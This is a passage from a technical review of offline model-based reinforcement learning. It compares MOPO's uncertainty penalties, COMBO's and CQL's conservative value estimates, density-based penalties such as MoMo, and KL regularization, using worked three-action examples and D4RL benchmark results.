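MOPO's practical version would still penalize this action heavily. Each network in its ensemble predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with spread Σᵢ, and the penalty uses the largest predicted spread:

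u(s,a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖

For the random payment, u stays near 1 no matter how many records there are. The measure also leaves out differences between the networks' average predictions. If one network predicts 1 and another predicts 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, u is 0.1 even though the predictions are 2 apart. *MOPO* says that the measure should capture both kinds of uncertainty, but it directly measures predicted noise, so *Revisiting Design Choices* calls it "max aleatoric".

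The measure can still work where the environment has no randomness, as in the simulated locomotion tasks in D4RL, a widely used collection of logged datasets. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all of the model's error on these tasks is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data or from a type of model that can't represent the true dynamics. With no real noise to fit, a network's predicted spread may reflect its own errors. But these tasks can't be used to measure how much performance is lost by penalizing harmless randomness. Benechehab and colleagues also question the need for an ensemble, and report better D4RL results from a single model that predicts the components of the next state one after another.

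*MOPO* compared several penalties on two tasks that required going beyond the logged behavior. The data came from two simulated robots learning to run forward, one with two legs and one with four. The experimenters then replaced the recorded rewards so that the two-legged robot had to jump while running and the four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle.

| Penalty | Return when jumping | Return at 30 degrees |
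|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 3,819 | Not available |
| None | −981 | 19 |
| Best logged episode, for comparison | 1,809 | 2,312 |

The penalty made a large difference on both tasks, although the unpenalized jumping runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across six runs. On the jumping task, using the true prediction error as the penalty worked no better than using the estimate, so a more accurate u might not have helped there. On a standard running dataset, the average return was about 6,400 with or without the penalty, but the unpenalized runs varied more.

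MOPO did less well when the task changed more. When the four-legged robot had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO's return was 841, about the same as the log's average of 847 and far below its best episode, at 1,954. At 90 degrees, MOPO's return was −503, compared with 839 for the best logged episode. A penalty can steer the policy away from bad predictions, but it can't make up for missing data on states that the new task requires.

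### How closely the estimates follow the error

*MOPO* acknowledges that its estimator has no theoretical guarantee, so λ has to be tuned. If u underestimates every error by the same factor, a larger λ corrects this. But if u is accurate in most places and close to zero at a few large errors, a λ large enough to penalize those errors properly would make the policy far too cautious elsewhere.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how well six uncertainty estimates track the model's true prediction error. It first trained models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on data that other policies had collected in the same environment. In a second test, closer to actual use, it trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their model-generated states and actions in the real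 simulator to obtain the true next states.

The table gives rank correlations for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A value of 1 means the estimate puts the errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means it has no consistent relationship with them.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
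| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the noise each model predicts with the disagreement between models. If two models predict means of 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average predicted variance is 1 and the variance between the means is also 1. The total variance is 2, so the ensemble standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The sixth estimate, the ensemble variance, omits the square root and had nearly the same rank correlations.

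On HalfCheetah, the three best estimates in the table were noticeably less reliable for policies that had exploited the model, which is where a penalty matters most. Even a high rank correlation would not show that MOPO's premise holds, because an estimate can rank the errors correctly and still understate them.

The comparison also tested how well the uncertainty estimates detected the largest 1% of errors. The best four gave a randomly chosen large error a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary step 92–93% of the time, but their average precision was only 0.20–0.27. This means that, averaged over detection thresholds, about a quarter or fewer of the flagged steps were among the largest errors. False alarms make the policy give up reward unnecessarily, and missed errors invalidate the lower bound.

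These estimates were worse at detecting distance from the log than at detecting model error. For the largest 10% of cases, the corresponding probabilities were 89–90% for model error and 76–79% for distance. This is reasonable for this kind of penalty, since a model can be accurate at a state the log doesn't contain.

### Penalty weight and rollout length

Other settings can matter as much as the uncertainty estimate itself. For most of its D4RL experiments, *MOPO* tried only 1 and 5 for the penalty weight λ and for the rollout length in steps. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* used an automated search to choose the type of penalty, its weight, the number of models (up to 15) and the rollout length (up to 50 steps). The average score over twelve datasets rose from 34.2 to 65.2, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The improvement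 was statistically significant on nine of the datasets.

On one Hopper dataset, the hyperparameter search kept MOPO's uncertainty measure but chose 12 models, a penalty weight of about 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. These changes raised the score from 24.9 to 105.8, so MOPO's low score on that dataset came mostly from its original settings.

Long rollouts were surprisingly successful, given that each prediction feeds into the next. In these tests, errors tended to occur in sudden spikes, and a rollout could return to realistic states afterwards. Longer rollouts made a spike more likely, but a large enough penalty could discourage the policy from exploiting it. The appropriate penalty weight, λ, also depends on the number of models. MOPO's u is a maximum, so adding networks tends to increase it, and a λ tuned for seven models may be too large for twelve.

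Like Wu and colleagues, *MOPO* selected its settings by testing policies in the real environment, which an offline learner can't do. One test in *Revisiting Design Choices* instead used a single configuration for every dataset, with 20-step rollouts and a weight that adjusted automatically during training. It scored 49.0, which suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on tuning for each task.

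### Sharp edges in the data

In *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing penalties are inaccurate in "cliff regions", where the density of logged data changes abruptly. A robot's joint limit can create a cliff region, because the log contains many positions up to the limit and none beyond it.

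Their test used a point moving on a plane. The log evenly covered a square with sides of length 1 and contained nothing outside it. The goal was inside the square, 0.1 from the top edge. The point started near the center and moved at most 0.05 in each direction per step, for up to 30 steps. Liu and colleagues compared their penalty with those of Count-MORL, which penalizes states and actions with few records, and MOBILE, which penalizes an ensemble's disagreement about value estimates. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.25 to 2, with five runs each.

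At low penalty weights, all three methods sent the point outside the square. At higher weights, Count-MORL and MOBILE kept it away from the edge, but also from the goal. Only the new method found the best path. It trains a diffusion model to estimate how steeply the density of the logged data changes, and makes the penalty proportional to the square of that slope. The penalty can therefore be small across the evenly covered interior and rise sharply at the edge.

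The test is very sensitive to small differences in the penalty. The reward is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the goal, so stopping 0.1 short of the goal lowers the reward per step only from 1 to 0.995. A penalty difference of just over 0.005 is enough to keep the policy from reaching the goal. The environment also only adds each movement to the current position, so a model might predict correctly outside the square too, and a penalty meant to follow model error need not follow the edge of the data. The failure to reach the goal is therefore better evidence against the two methods than the shape of their penalties. In the larger benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report an average D4RL score of 82.0 for their method and 80.0 for MOBILE, a much smaller difference than in this test.

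### Overestimated values at the end of a rollout

MOPO's theorem also assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for the penalized rewards. A problem called edge-of-reach can prevent this. Liu and colleagues describe it as overestimated value at states that the policy can reach only in the final steps of a rollout, and they attribute its discovery to work on an algorithm called RAVL.

This can happen because each update to Q uses the estimated value of the next state. In a five-step rollout, training updates Q at the first five states, and the update at the fifth uses the estimated value of the sixth. If the sixth state is never among the first five states of another rollout and never appears in the log, training never directly corrects its value. With γ = 0.9, an overestimate of 10 there adds 9 to the target at the fifth state and up to 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 to the target at the first.

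In this calculation, the value could be too high even if the model's predictions and error estimate were perfect. In that case u would be zero, and the penalty would have no effect. Longer rollouts might reduce the number of states that appear only at the end, which may be one reason they performed well in the comparison above.

### Confident predictions on unfamiliar input

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that uncertainty estimates derived from predictions can stay low on unfamiliar input, because a network can make a precise prediction for a state-action pair it has never seen.

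Their alternative, LucidWM, trains the model to measure evidence separately. The model's output for each possible next state becomes a nonnegative amount of evidence. These amounts sum to S, and the uncertainty is 2/(2 + S) when the prior weight is 2. An S of 198 gives an uncertainty of 0.01, and an S of 2 gives 0.5. A training penalty pushes the evidence towards zero, and only observed transitions raise it. LucidWM multiplies a trust factor along the rollout instead of subtracting the uncertainty from the reward, and it relies less on later simulated rewards as trust falls. An uncertainty of 0.1 at each of ten steps reduces trust to about 0.39.

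In one test, a sealed room in a maze was opened after training. A good uncertainty estimate should be higher for views of the new room than for familiar views. On DreamerV3, one of four models in the study, the entropy of the prediction ranked such pairs correctly 31% of the time and an ensemble of separately trained models 21%, both worse than chance. LucidWM's measure ranked 77% correctly. In a separate test with a simulated walking robot, LucidWM's measure triggered an alarm before all 20 falls, while entropy triggered none.

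Those maze scores use uncertainty after the new observation has arrived, but a reward penalty has to work inside a rollout, before any real observation. A second test, closer to that situation, replaced the actions in simulated rollouts with random ones and measured how much each uncertainty estimate increased. On DreamerV3's walking task, LucidWM's measure rose by 30%, entropy by 3% and a small ensemble of added prediction heads by 4%. With another model, OC-STORM, the other two measures also rose sharply on the same task, entropy to 2.74 times its original level and the small ensemble to 4.18 times, compared with 5.62 times for LucidWM's measure. These ratios are hard to compare between measures, because a measure that starts near zero can double after a tiny absolute change.

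The results support the warning about precise predictions more strongly than they support abandoning ensembles. Wen and colleagues did not include separately trained models in the random-action test, and in the maze test they reported a result for such an ensemble on only one of the four models. Because of similar doubts, COMBO does not estimate uncertainty at all.

### A robot trained without a physics simulator

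A robotics study from the previous year provides a stronger case for ensemble disagreement. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a model, RWM-O, on logged movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model has five prediction heads that share a recurrent network. The penalty uses the variance between the heads' average predictions, so it measures their disagreement and excludes the noise that each head predicts.

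Li and colleagues checked the estimate by giving the model 32 steps of recorded history and then feeding its predictions back into it, at 50 steps per second of robot time. Prediction error grew over the rollout, and the disagreement followed it closely, but the predicted noise stayed low. So a penalty like MOPO's would probably have missed much of the growing error, although the environment had little randomness.

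They then trained policies in RWM-O with different penalty weights, using a version of MOPO built on the policy optimizer PPO, which they call MOPO-PPO:

- At λ of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high simulated rewards but collided, fell or failed to walk when tested on the real dynamics.
- At λ = 1, simulated reward rose steadily, and the policy also performed well in the test.
- At λ of 2 or more, the robot often stood still or made only small movements.

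The pattern is the same as in the three-action example, but the useful range is much narrower. Both a smaller and a larger weight failed, each within a factor of two of the weight that worked. Li and colleagues warn that other tasks may need different values.

MOPO-PPO also outperformed versions without a penalty on simulated arm, humanoid and four-legged tasks. The advantage was largest in locomotion, where model exploitation led to falls. On the arm task, broad enough data made the penalty less important.

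Finally, Li and colleagues trained a walking policy on about an hour of data (180,000 transitions) from a physical robot, then ran it on the robot. They describe it as the first locomotion policy learned entirely from offline data with a learned model and successfully deployed on a robot. The data came from an expert walking policy and contained no falls or collisions, so the model only had to be accurate over a narrow range of movements. The result shows that the method can work on a physical robot under those conditions, but it only weakly tests whether disagreement reveals errors far from the logged data.

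## COMBO: lowering values on simulated data without estimating uncertainty

COMBO does not estimate the learned model's uncertainty, although reviews often group it with methods that do. Like MOPO, it trains a policy on rollouts, but it leaves the predicted rewards unchanged and instead lowers Q on state-action pairs from the rollouts and raises it on pairs from the log. A review by He lists COMBO with MOReL and MOPO but notes that it needs no uncertainty estimate. For the same reason, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* separates it from methods that penalize rewards.

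*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), an earlier method that penalizes values in a similar way but uses no learned model.

### Conservative Q-learning

Ordinary training fits Q(s,a) to a target y = r + γQ(s′,a′) at each logged step. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term, so that training minimizes

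κ · (E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_log[Q(s,a)]) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

Both averages in the new term use logged states. E_μ uses actions drawn from a distribution μ that gives higher probability to actions with high current Q-values, while E_log uses the logged actions. Minimizing the difference lowers Q for actions drawn from μ and raises it for logged actions.

If Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

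Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − κ · [μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]

The correction is zero when μ matches π_b. Without the raising term, the −1 would disappear, and CQL would deduct κ even from a policy that copied the log. With a large enough κ, that simpler version is guaranteed to underestimate the value of every action in the logged states. The full version guarantees only that the policy's average value in each logged state is not overestimated. This requires μ to equal the current policy π and κ to be large enough to outweigh sampling error. A hundred times as many records at each state reduce the required κ by a factor of ten.

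With μ = π, the average deduction in a state is κ · Σ π(a) · [π(a)/π_b(a) − 1]. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. CQL therefore regularizes behavior implicitly, without fitting a model of π_b.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare actions much more steeply than the KL divergence does. In the three-action example, it is 9.1 for a policy that always takes a₂ and 999 for one that always takes a₃, compared with KL divergences of 2.31 and 6.91. Suppose training uses the predicted rewards as targets, and the policy moves in small steps towards actions with higher Q, with Q refitted after each step. At κ = 0.1, the policy settles at 97% a₂ and 3% a₃ and earns 1.94, whereas no KL weight gave more than about 1.25. But if the true reward for a₃ had been 4, the same policy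 would have earned only 2.06.

In practice, Kumar and colleagues replace E_μ[Q] with log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), a smooth version of the maximum over actions. The change takes about 20 lines of code. In one test on the Atari game Q*bert, with 1% of the data from an earlier training run, CQL scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the better of the two other methods.

CQL learns values only at logged states, so it can't use a model's predictions about states missing from the log. COMBO extends CQL's value penalty to those states.

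### COMBO's training loop

COMBO works as follows:

1. Fit seven neural networks to the log, each predicting a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out steps.
2. Start from logged states and run a rollout policy in the model for a fixed number of steps, between 1 and 25 in the experiments. Pick one of the five networks at random to make the predictions. Add the results to a pool of simulated data.
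3. Update Q by minimizing κ · (E_ρ[Q(s,a)] − E_log[Q(s,a)]) + ½ · E_mix[(Q(s,a) − y)²]. E_ρ averages over simulated pairs, and E_mix over a mixture of logged and simulated steps.
4. Change the policy to favor actions with higher Q, and repeat from step 2.

The five networks form an ensemble, but COMBO never measures how much their predictions differ. The ensemble only supplies varied rollouts.

Step 3 also distinguishes COMBO from CQL with added rollouts. COMBO lowers Q at the simulated states, whereas CQL with rollouts would lower it for unlogged actions at logged states. Yu and colleagues tested this simpler method on three tasks that required new behavior, and it did worse than COMBO on all three.

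### Deriving the penalty

The size of the penalty depends on three distributions over state-action pairs:

- ρ(s,a) is the share of discounted visits that the current policy makes to the pair in the learned model.
- d(s,a) is the pair's share of the log.
- d_f(s,a) is the pair's share of the mixture that trains Q. A fraction f of the mixture comes from the log and the rest from rollouts.

When the rollouts follow the current policy, d_f = f·d + (1 − f)·ρ.

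For a table of values, the part of the objective that involves a single entry Q(s,a) is

κ · [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] · Q(s,a) + ½ · d_f(s,a) · [Q(s,a) − y(s,a)]²

Its derivative is κ(ρ − d) + d_f · (Q − y). Setting this to zero gives

Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − κ · [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

Suppose f = 0.5 and a pair makes up 10% of simulated visits and 1% of the log. Then d_f is 0.055, and the update lowers Q by κ × 0.09/0.055 = 1.64κ. If the two percentages are swapped, the update raises Q by the same amount.

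The deduction ranges from −κ/f, when the policy never visits a logged pair in the model (ρ is zero), to κ/(1 − f), when the log never contains a simulated pair (d is zero). A negative deduction is a bonus. The range is −2κ to 2κ with f = 0.5 and −1.25κ to 5κ with f = 0.8. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.8 also raises the deduction in the first case above from 1.64κ to 3.21κ. This fits the observation in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a larger f makes the value estimates more conservative.

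These limits apply to a single update. Each target includes the next state's value, so deductions accumulate along a path. At γ = 0.9, a deduction of 2κ at every step adds up to 20κ. The upper limit also assumes that the rollouts follow the current policy, but in some experiments Yu and colleagues used a rollout policy that chose actions uniformly at random. If the pair in the first case made up only 0.1% of the visits in such rollouts, d_f would be 0.0055 and the deduction would be 16.4κ.

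### Visit frequency and model error

The formula does not measure whether the model's prediction is correct. With f = 0.5 and rollouts from the current policy, COMBO deducts 2κ from any two simulated pairs that never occur in the log, even if the model is exactly right about the first and overestimates the reward of the second by 4. An accurate uncertainty penalty would lower only the second.

Model errors can still affect the penalty indirectly. If a wrong prediction leads the rollout to a state unlike any in the log, COMBO lowers the values there. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* mentions a comparison with adversarial training, in which one network learns to tell generated data from real data. With a neural network for Q, the lowering and raising terms would largely cancel wherever simulated and logged pairs are similar. COMBO could therefore penalize a wrong prediction much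 less if it leads to a familiar, valuable state.

The three-action example shows the effect that the upper limit on the deduction can have. The table uses f = 0.5, the predicted rewards as targets, and the same small policy steps as the CQL calculation.

| κ | Probability of a₃ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 1.12 |

No κ gives more than about 1.15, only slightly better than copying the log. CQL could deduct up to 999κ from a₃, so a small κ lowered a₃'s value enough without much effect on a₂'s. COMBO can deduct at most about 2κ, so it needs a much larger κ, which also makes the policy less likely to switch to a₂. The example leaves out COMBO's main advantage, though, because a problem with one state has no unfamiliar states for the model to simulate.

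The penalty can also make the policy harder to improve. According to the paper on RAMBO, a method that trains the model itself to make pessimistic predictions, COMBO's updates create local maxima in Q that last throughout training. If Q is high around logged actions and low just outside them, a policy that improves in small steps may never reach a better action beyond the low region.

Yu and colleagues' implementation is more complicated than the formula. For most tasks, they drew the states in E_ρ from the mixture of logged and simulated data, so COMBO also lowered values for some actions at logged states, as CQL does. The actions had high current Q-values, estimated from a small random sample. To choose κ and f without testing in the real environment, they tried a few values and kept the setting with the lowest E_ρ[Q] − E_log[Q].

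### The lower bound

Yu and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 states that, for a large enough κ, the learned values do not overestimate the policy's true value on average over the starting states:

E[Q̂(s,a)] ≤ E[Q(s,a)]

Here Q̂ is the learned value function, Q is the true one, and the policy chooses the actions. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, with values stored in a table. It also assumes that estimates from the log converge to the true rewards and transition probabilities as the number of records grows.

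The proof depends on the average deduction under the policy's simulated visits:

ν(ρ,f) = Σ ρ(s,a) · [ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)] / d_f(s,a)

Yu and colleagues show that, for rollouts from the current policy, ν is never negative and is zero only if ρ = d or f = 0. In all other cases, raising κ lowers the estimate without changing the possible overestimates from limited data and model error, so with a large enough κ the reduction outweighs them. A small κ is enough if the log is large and f is closer to 1, or if the model is accurate and f is closer to 0.

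But the required κ depends on the size of the model's error, which an offline learner doesn't know. Although COMBO avoids estimating that error at each state and action, its guarantee still requires a single κ large enough to cover it. For a policy that always takes a₃ in the example, the model overestimates the reward by 4 and COMBO deducts about 2κ, so the lower bound holds only if κ is at least about 2. MOPO's guarantee had a similar gap, because it required u to be at least as large as the error everywhere.

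The bound holds only on average across states, so the estimated values of individual states can still be too high. Yu and colleagues note that COMBO overestimates the values of some logged states, and their Proposition 4.2 gives a condition under which its estimates are less conservative than CQL's.

### The improvement guarantee

Proposition 4.3 compares the learned policy π̂ with the behavior policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

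J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

where ζ has three main parts:

- a sampling error, multiplied by f, that shrinks as the log grows and increases as π̂ moves away from π_b
- a model error, multiplied by 1 − f
- a deduction of κC/(1 − γ), which makes the guarantee stronger

The constant C comes from a further condition, that the average penalty ν must be larger for the learned policy than for π_b by at least a positive constant C. Yu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the model should be most accurate in the states π_b visits, so the simulated visits of π_b should resemble the log. The condition can't hold at f = 0, where ν is zero for every policy.

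In the full statement in the paper's appendix, the model-error part is 4(1 − f)γ·r_max/(1 − γ)² times the total variation distance between the learned and true dynamics. With γ = 0.9, f = 0.5 and rewards between −1 and 1, this is 180 times the distance, or 1.8 for a distance of 0.01. The last part of ζ is 10κC, so to offset the model error alone, κC must be at least 0.18, which means κ must be at least 1.8 if C is 0.1.

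The paper concludes that a large enough κ can make ζ negative, which would guarantee an improvement over π_b. But C depends on the learned policy, which changes with κ. The proof assumes that π̂ has the highest penalized return, so κC/(1 − γ) can't exceed the improvement over π_b predicted for π̂ in training, and C must eventually shrink as κ grows. The proposition therefore guarantees an improvement only if the predicted improvement is large enough to outweigh the possible errors, and raising κ can't make it large enough.

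### Testing MOPO's uncertainty estimate

Yu and colleagues' case for avoiding uncertainty estimates rests partly on a small experiment with the jumping and 30-degree running tasks from *MOPO*. For each task, they scaled the model's true error and MOPO's uncertainty measure, the largest predicted spread, to lie between 0 and 1, then fitted a straight line to predict the error from the measure. They found that the measure did not predict the error accurately on either task, and suggested that this might be the main reason for MOPO's weaker results there.

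The test covers one uncertainty measure and two tasks, and leaves out the ensemble disagreement that MOReL uses. A straight line can fit badly even when a measure ranks the errors in roughly the right order, and this measure did rank them that way in the larger comparison in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. That comparison used different data, so the two results are compatible, but it makes it hard to defend a general claim that uncertainty estimates fail.

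The jumping task also casts doubt on the suggested explanation for MOPO's results. MOPO did no better there when its penalty used the true prediction error, so inaccurate uncertainty estimates probably did not limit its performance on that task. COMBO outperformed MOPO on both tasks, but the two methods differ in more than their use of uncertainty estimates.

### Penalties based on data density

Some methods measure how familiar a state-action pair is and use the result both to constrain the policy and to represent uncertainty. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) introduces one such method, MoMo. It trains a network to output a score M(s,a) between 0 and 1, with high scores for logged pairs and low scores for random actions at logged states. MoMo uses M as an unnormalized model of the behavior policy and 1 − M as an estimate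 of epistemic uncertainty.

MoMo uses this score in three places. The policy maximizes Q(s,a) + log M(s,a), which discourages unfamiliar actions. The target for Q becomes r + γ · [Q(s′,a′) + log M(s′,a′)], so an action also loses value if it leads to an unfamiliar state-action pair. MoMo also multiplies the scores along each rollout and stops the rollout when the product falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 for the locomotion tasks. If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps and 0.941 after six, so the rollout stops at step six. Unlike MOReL, MoMo adds no terminal penalty when it stops a rollout.

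In the three-action example, with random actions drawn equally from all three, an exact fit to MoMo's training objective gives scores M of 1, 0.297 and 0.003. Adding log M (0, −1.21 and −5.81) changes the predicted rewards from 1, 2 and 4 to 1, 0.79 and −1.81, so the policy chooses a₁ and earns 1. Multiplying log M by a weight between about 0.44 and 0.82 would make it choose a₂ and earn 2.

MoMo is closer to behavior regularization than to MOPO, because M depends on where the logged data lie and not on the model's predictions. Like COMBO, it penalizes an unfamiliar pair even if the model predicts the outcome correctly. But MoMo measures familiarity directly, whereas COMBO, according to Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, assumes that every simulated state is outside the data. COMBO's formula is less strict than they describe, since it raises the value of any pair more common in the log than in the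 simulation.

A density score must also be reliable on the simulated states where the method uses it. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt warn that their network extrapolates poorly to states outside the logged data, which is why MoMo cuts rollouts short. When they lowered the threshold and let rollouts go further from the data, performance fell.

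## Which approach is less conservative

Researchers use "less conservative" in three senses. A method can have a tighter lower bound on value, meaning one closer to the policy's true value. It can allow a larger set of policies. Or it can lose less real reward to caution. Reward lost because a policy exploits the model is a separate kind of loss, since it results from too little caution.

A method can do well in one sense and badly in another, as the three-action example shows. In the table, the value estimate for the KL penalty is the predicted reward minus the penalty.

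| Method | Logged actions ruled out | Value estimate | True reward | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | None | 1.17 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| Uncertainty penalty, λ = 4/3 | None | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |
| Support constraint, 1% | a₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The KL penalty's estimate is only 0.04 below the true reward, compared with 0.13 for the uncertainty penalty, but the KL policy gives up 0.79 in reward. The support constraint is the only one that rules out a logged action, and it gives up no reward. The KL estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound, since at τ = 0.5 it is 1.36 while the policy's true reward is 1.16.

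### A correct model and a poor log

The main argument for uncertainty penalties is that they shrink as the model improves. If the model is exact and u is zero everywhere, the method deducts nothing and the optimizer finds the best policy, as MOPO's theorem implies.

A fixed KL weight doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If the model correctly predicted a reward of 0 for a₃, the KL-penalized policy at τ = 1 would earn 1.23, hardly more than the 1.21 it earns with the error. Almost all the reward it loses is therefore due to staying near the log, and τ would have to fall to about 0.15 before the policy took a₂ 99% of the time.

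Hu and colleagues measured this disadvantage on a seven-by-seven grid, where an agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to a goal at the upper right. Each move gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. The log contained 10,000 moves by a policy that went down or left with probability 0.4 each and up or right with probability 0.1 each. It still included the moves needed for the best route. Under a KL penalty, a correct move becomes more likely than a wrong one only if its Q-value is higher by more than τ · log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39τ.

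With larger values of τ, the behavior-regularized policy fell short of the best route. Hu and colleagues' method, which repeatedly replaces the reference with the latest policy, found the best route at every τ they tried. They did not test an uncertainty penalty, so the experiment shows that a fixed reference can keep a policy from finding the best route, but not that an uncertainty penalty would have done better.

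### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

In practice u is never exact, and an inflated u can rule out a good action that the log records many times. Suppose a₂'s reward still averages 2 but is now random, so that a penalty based on predicted noise gives it a u of 1.5, while u stays at 0.05 for a₁ and 3 for a₃. No λ now selects a₂. Below a λ of about 1.02, the optimizer chooses a₃ and gets a reward of 0, and above that it chooses a₁ and gets a reward of 1. The inflated estimate reduces reward at high λ and fails to prevent exploitation at low λ. It does not affect the KL penalty, which does not depend on u.

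An exact u can also hurt performance, because it measures the size of an error but not its direction. If a₃ had a true value of 4 and the model predicted 2.5, an unpenalized optimizer would correctly choose it. At λ = 1, subtracting the exact error of 1.5 lowers a₃'s score to 1, so the optimizer chooses a₂ instead and loses 2 in value.

Lin and colleagues tested a noisy problem in which an agent had to sell a currency holding within a fixed period while the exchange rate fluctuated at random. The behavior policy held rather than sold 80% of the time. MOPO had trouble converging, while Lin and colleagues' method, PSPO, which uses a KL penalty and no uncertainty penalty, earned higher and steadier returns. But COMBO, which doesn't estimate uncertainty, also struggled, so inflated uncertainty estimates may not be the main reason for MOPO's difficulty.

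A KL penalty can also keep the policy close to a reference policy that favors high-value logged actions, rather than to the average behavior in the log. MABE, the algorithm from *Behavioral Priors and Dynamics Models*, fits this reference by weighting each logged action by exp(ω/η). The term ω is the action's estimated value, rescaled by the largest logged reward, and η controls how strongly the reference favors high values.

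In the three-action example, suppose the weights use the logged rewards without rescaling and η is 0.5. The log correctly records a reward of 0 for a₃, so the reference becomes 55% a₁, 45% a₂ and almost no a₃. A KL penalty towards this reference at τ = 1 gives a policy that earns 1.69, even with the model's wrong prediction for a₃. With the original behavior policy as the reference, no value of τ gave a policy that earned more than about 1.25. The paper reports that weighting also made training more stable and improved final performance. The gain depends on good estimates of ω, though, and in MABE those come from another learned value function.

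### What Proposition 4.2 compares

COMBO's paper has a formal result about conservatism, but it concerns only value estimates and compares COMBO only with CQL. Let Δ_COMBO and Δ_CQL be the average Q-values that the two methods learn for the current policy's actions in logged states. Proposition 4.2 states that Δ_COMBO ≥ Δ_CQL if

E_ρ[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] − E_{s∼log, a∼π}[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] ≤ 0

The first average is over the policy's simulated visits, ρ, and the second is over states from the log with actions from the policy. Both measure how much more often the policy takes its actions than π_b does. Each equals 1 plus the average chi-squared divergence between the two policies, so the condition requires the average divergence to be no larger in simulated states than in logged ones.

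Suppose that in logged states the policy always takes an action that π_b takes half the time, so the ratio is 2. In simulated states it always takes one that π_b takes 10% of the time, so the ratio is 10. The expression is then 8, and the condition fails. If the two ratios are swapped, the expression is −8 and the proposition applies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so even when it fails, COMBO may still have the higher estimates.

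Yu and colleagues expect the expression to be negative in practice because COMBO mainly penalizes unfamiliar simulated states rather than logged ones. But the sign also depends on how the two policies differ in each set of states, and a policy that drifts towards rare actions in unfamiliar states would make the expression positive. Their implementation also lowers some values at logged states, contrary to the argument's assumption that COMBO leaves those values unchanged.

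A higher estimate is a tighter lower bound only if it is below the true value. COMBO's lower bound applies to the average value over starting states. Proposition 4.2 instead compares COMBO's and CQL's estimates averaged over logged states, where COMBO can overestimate. It shows when COMBO is less pessimistic than CQL, but not that COMBO's estimates are more accurate or that its policy is better. There is no equivalent result for KL-regularized methods or MOPO.

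### Tasks with a changed reward

Changing the reward after logging tests more directly how much reward is lost through caution, because the best behavior then differs from what the behavior policy was meant to do. Yu and colleagues used three such tasks, including MOPO's jumping and 30-degree running tasks.

For the third task, they trained policies to open a door with a robot arm. Half the log came from a fully trained policy and half from a partly trained one. They then changed the recorded rewards so that the arm earned 1 when the door was closed and 0 otherwise. The table gives returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the third, averaged over six runs.

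| Task | Average in the log | Best logged episode | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping (halfcheetah-jump) | −1022.6 | 1808.6 | 5308.7 | 4016.6 | 3228.7 | 741.1 |
| Running at 30 degrees (ant-angle) | 866.7 | 2311.9 | 2776.9 | 2530.9 | 2660.3 | 2473.4 |
| Closing the door (sawyer-door-close) | 5% | 100% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

COMBO had the highest average return on every task. The differences were large for jumping and door closing but small for angled running, where its return was 4% above MOReL's. Yu and colleagues chose COMBO's settings without testing policies in the real environment, which makes its lead more impressive.

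All three methods that use a learned model outperformed CQL, which doesn't use one. On the jumping task, CQL scored below the best logged episode. The learned model may explain much of the difference.

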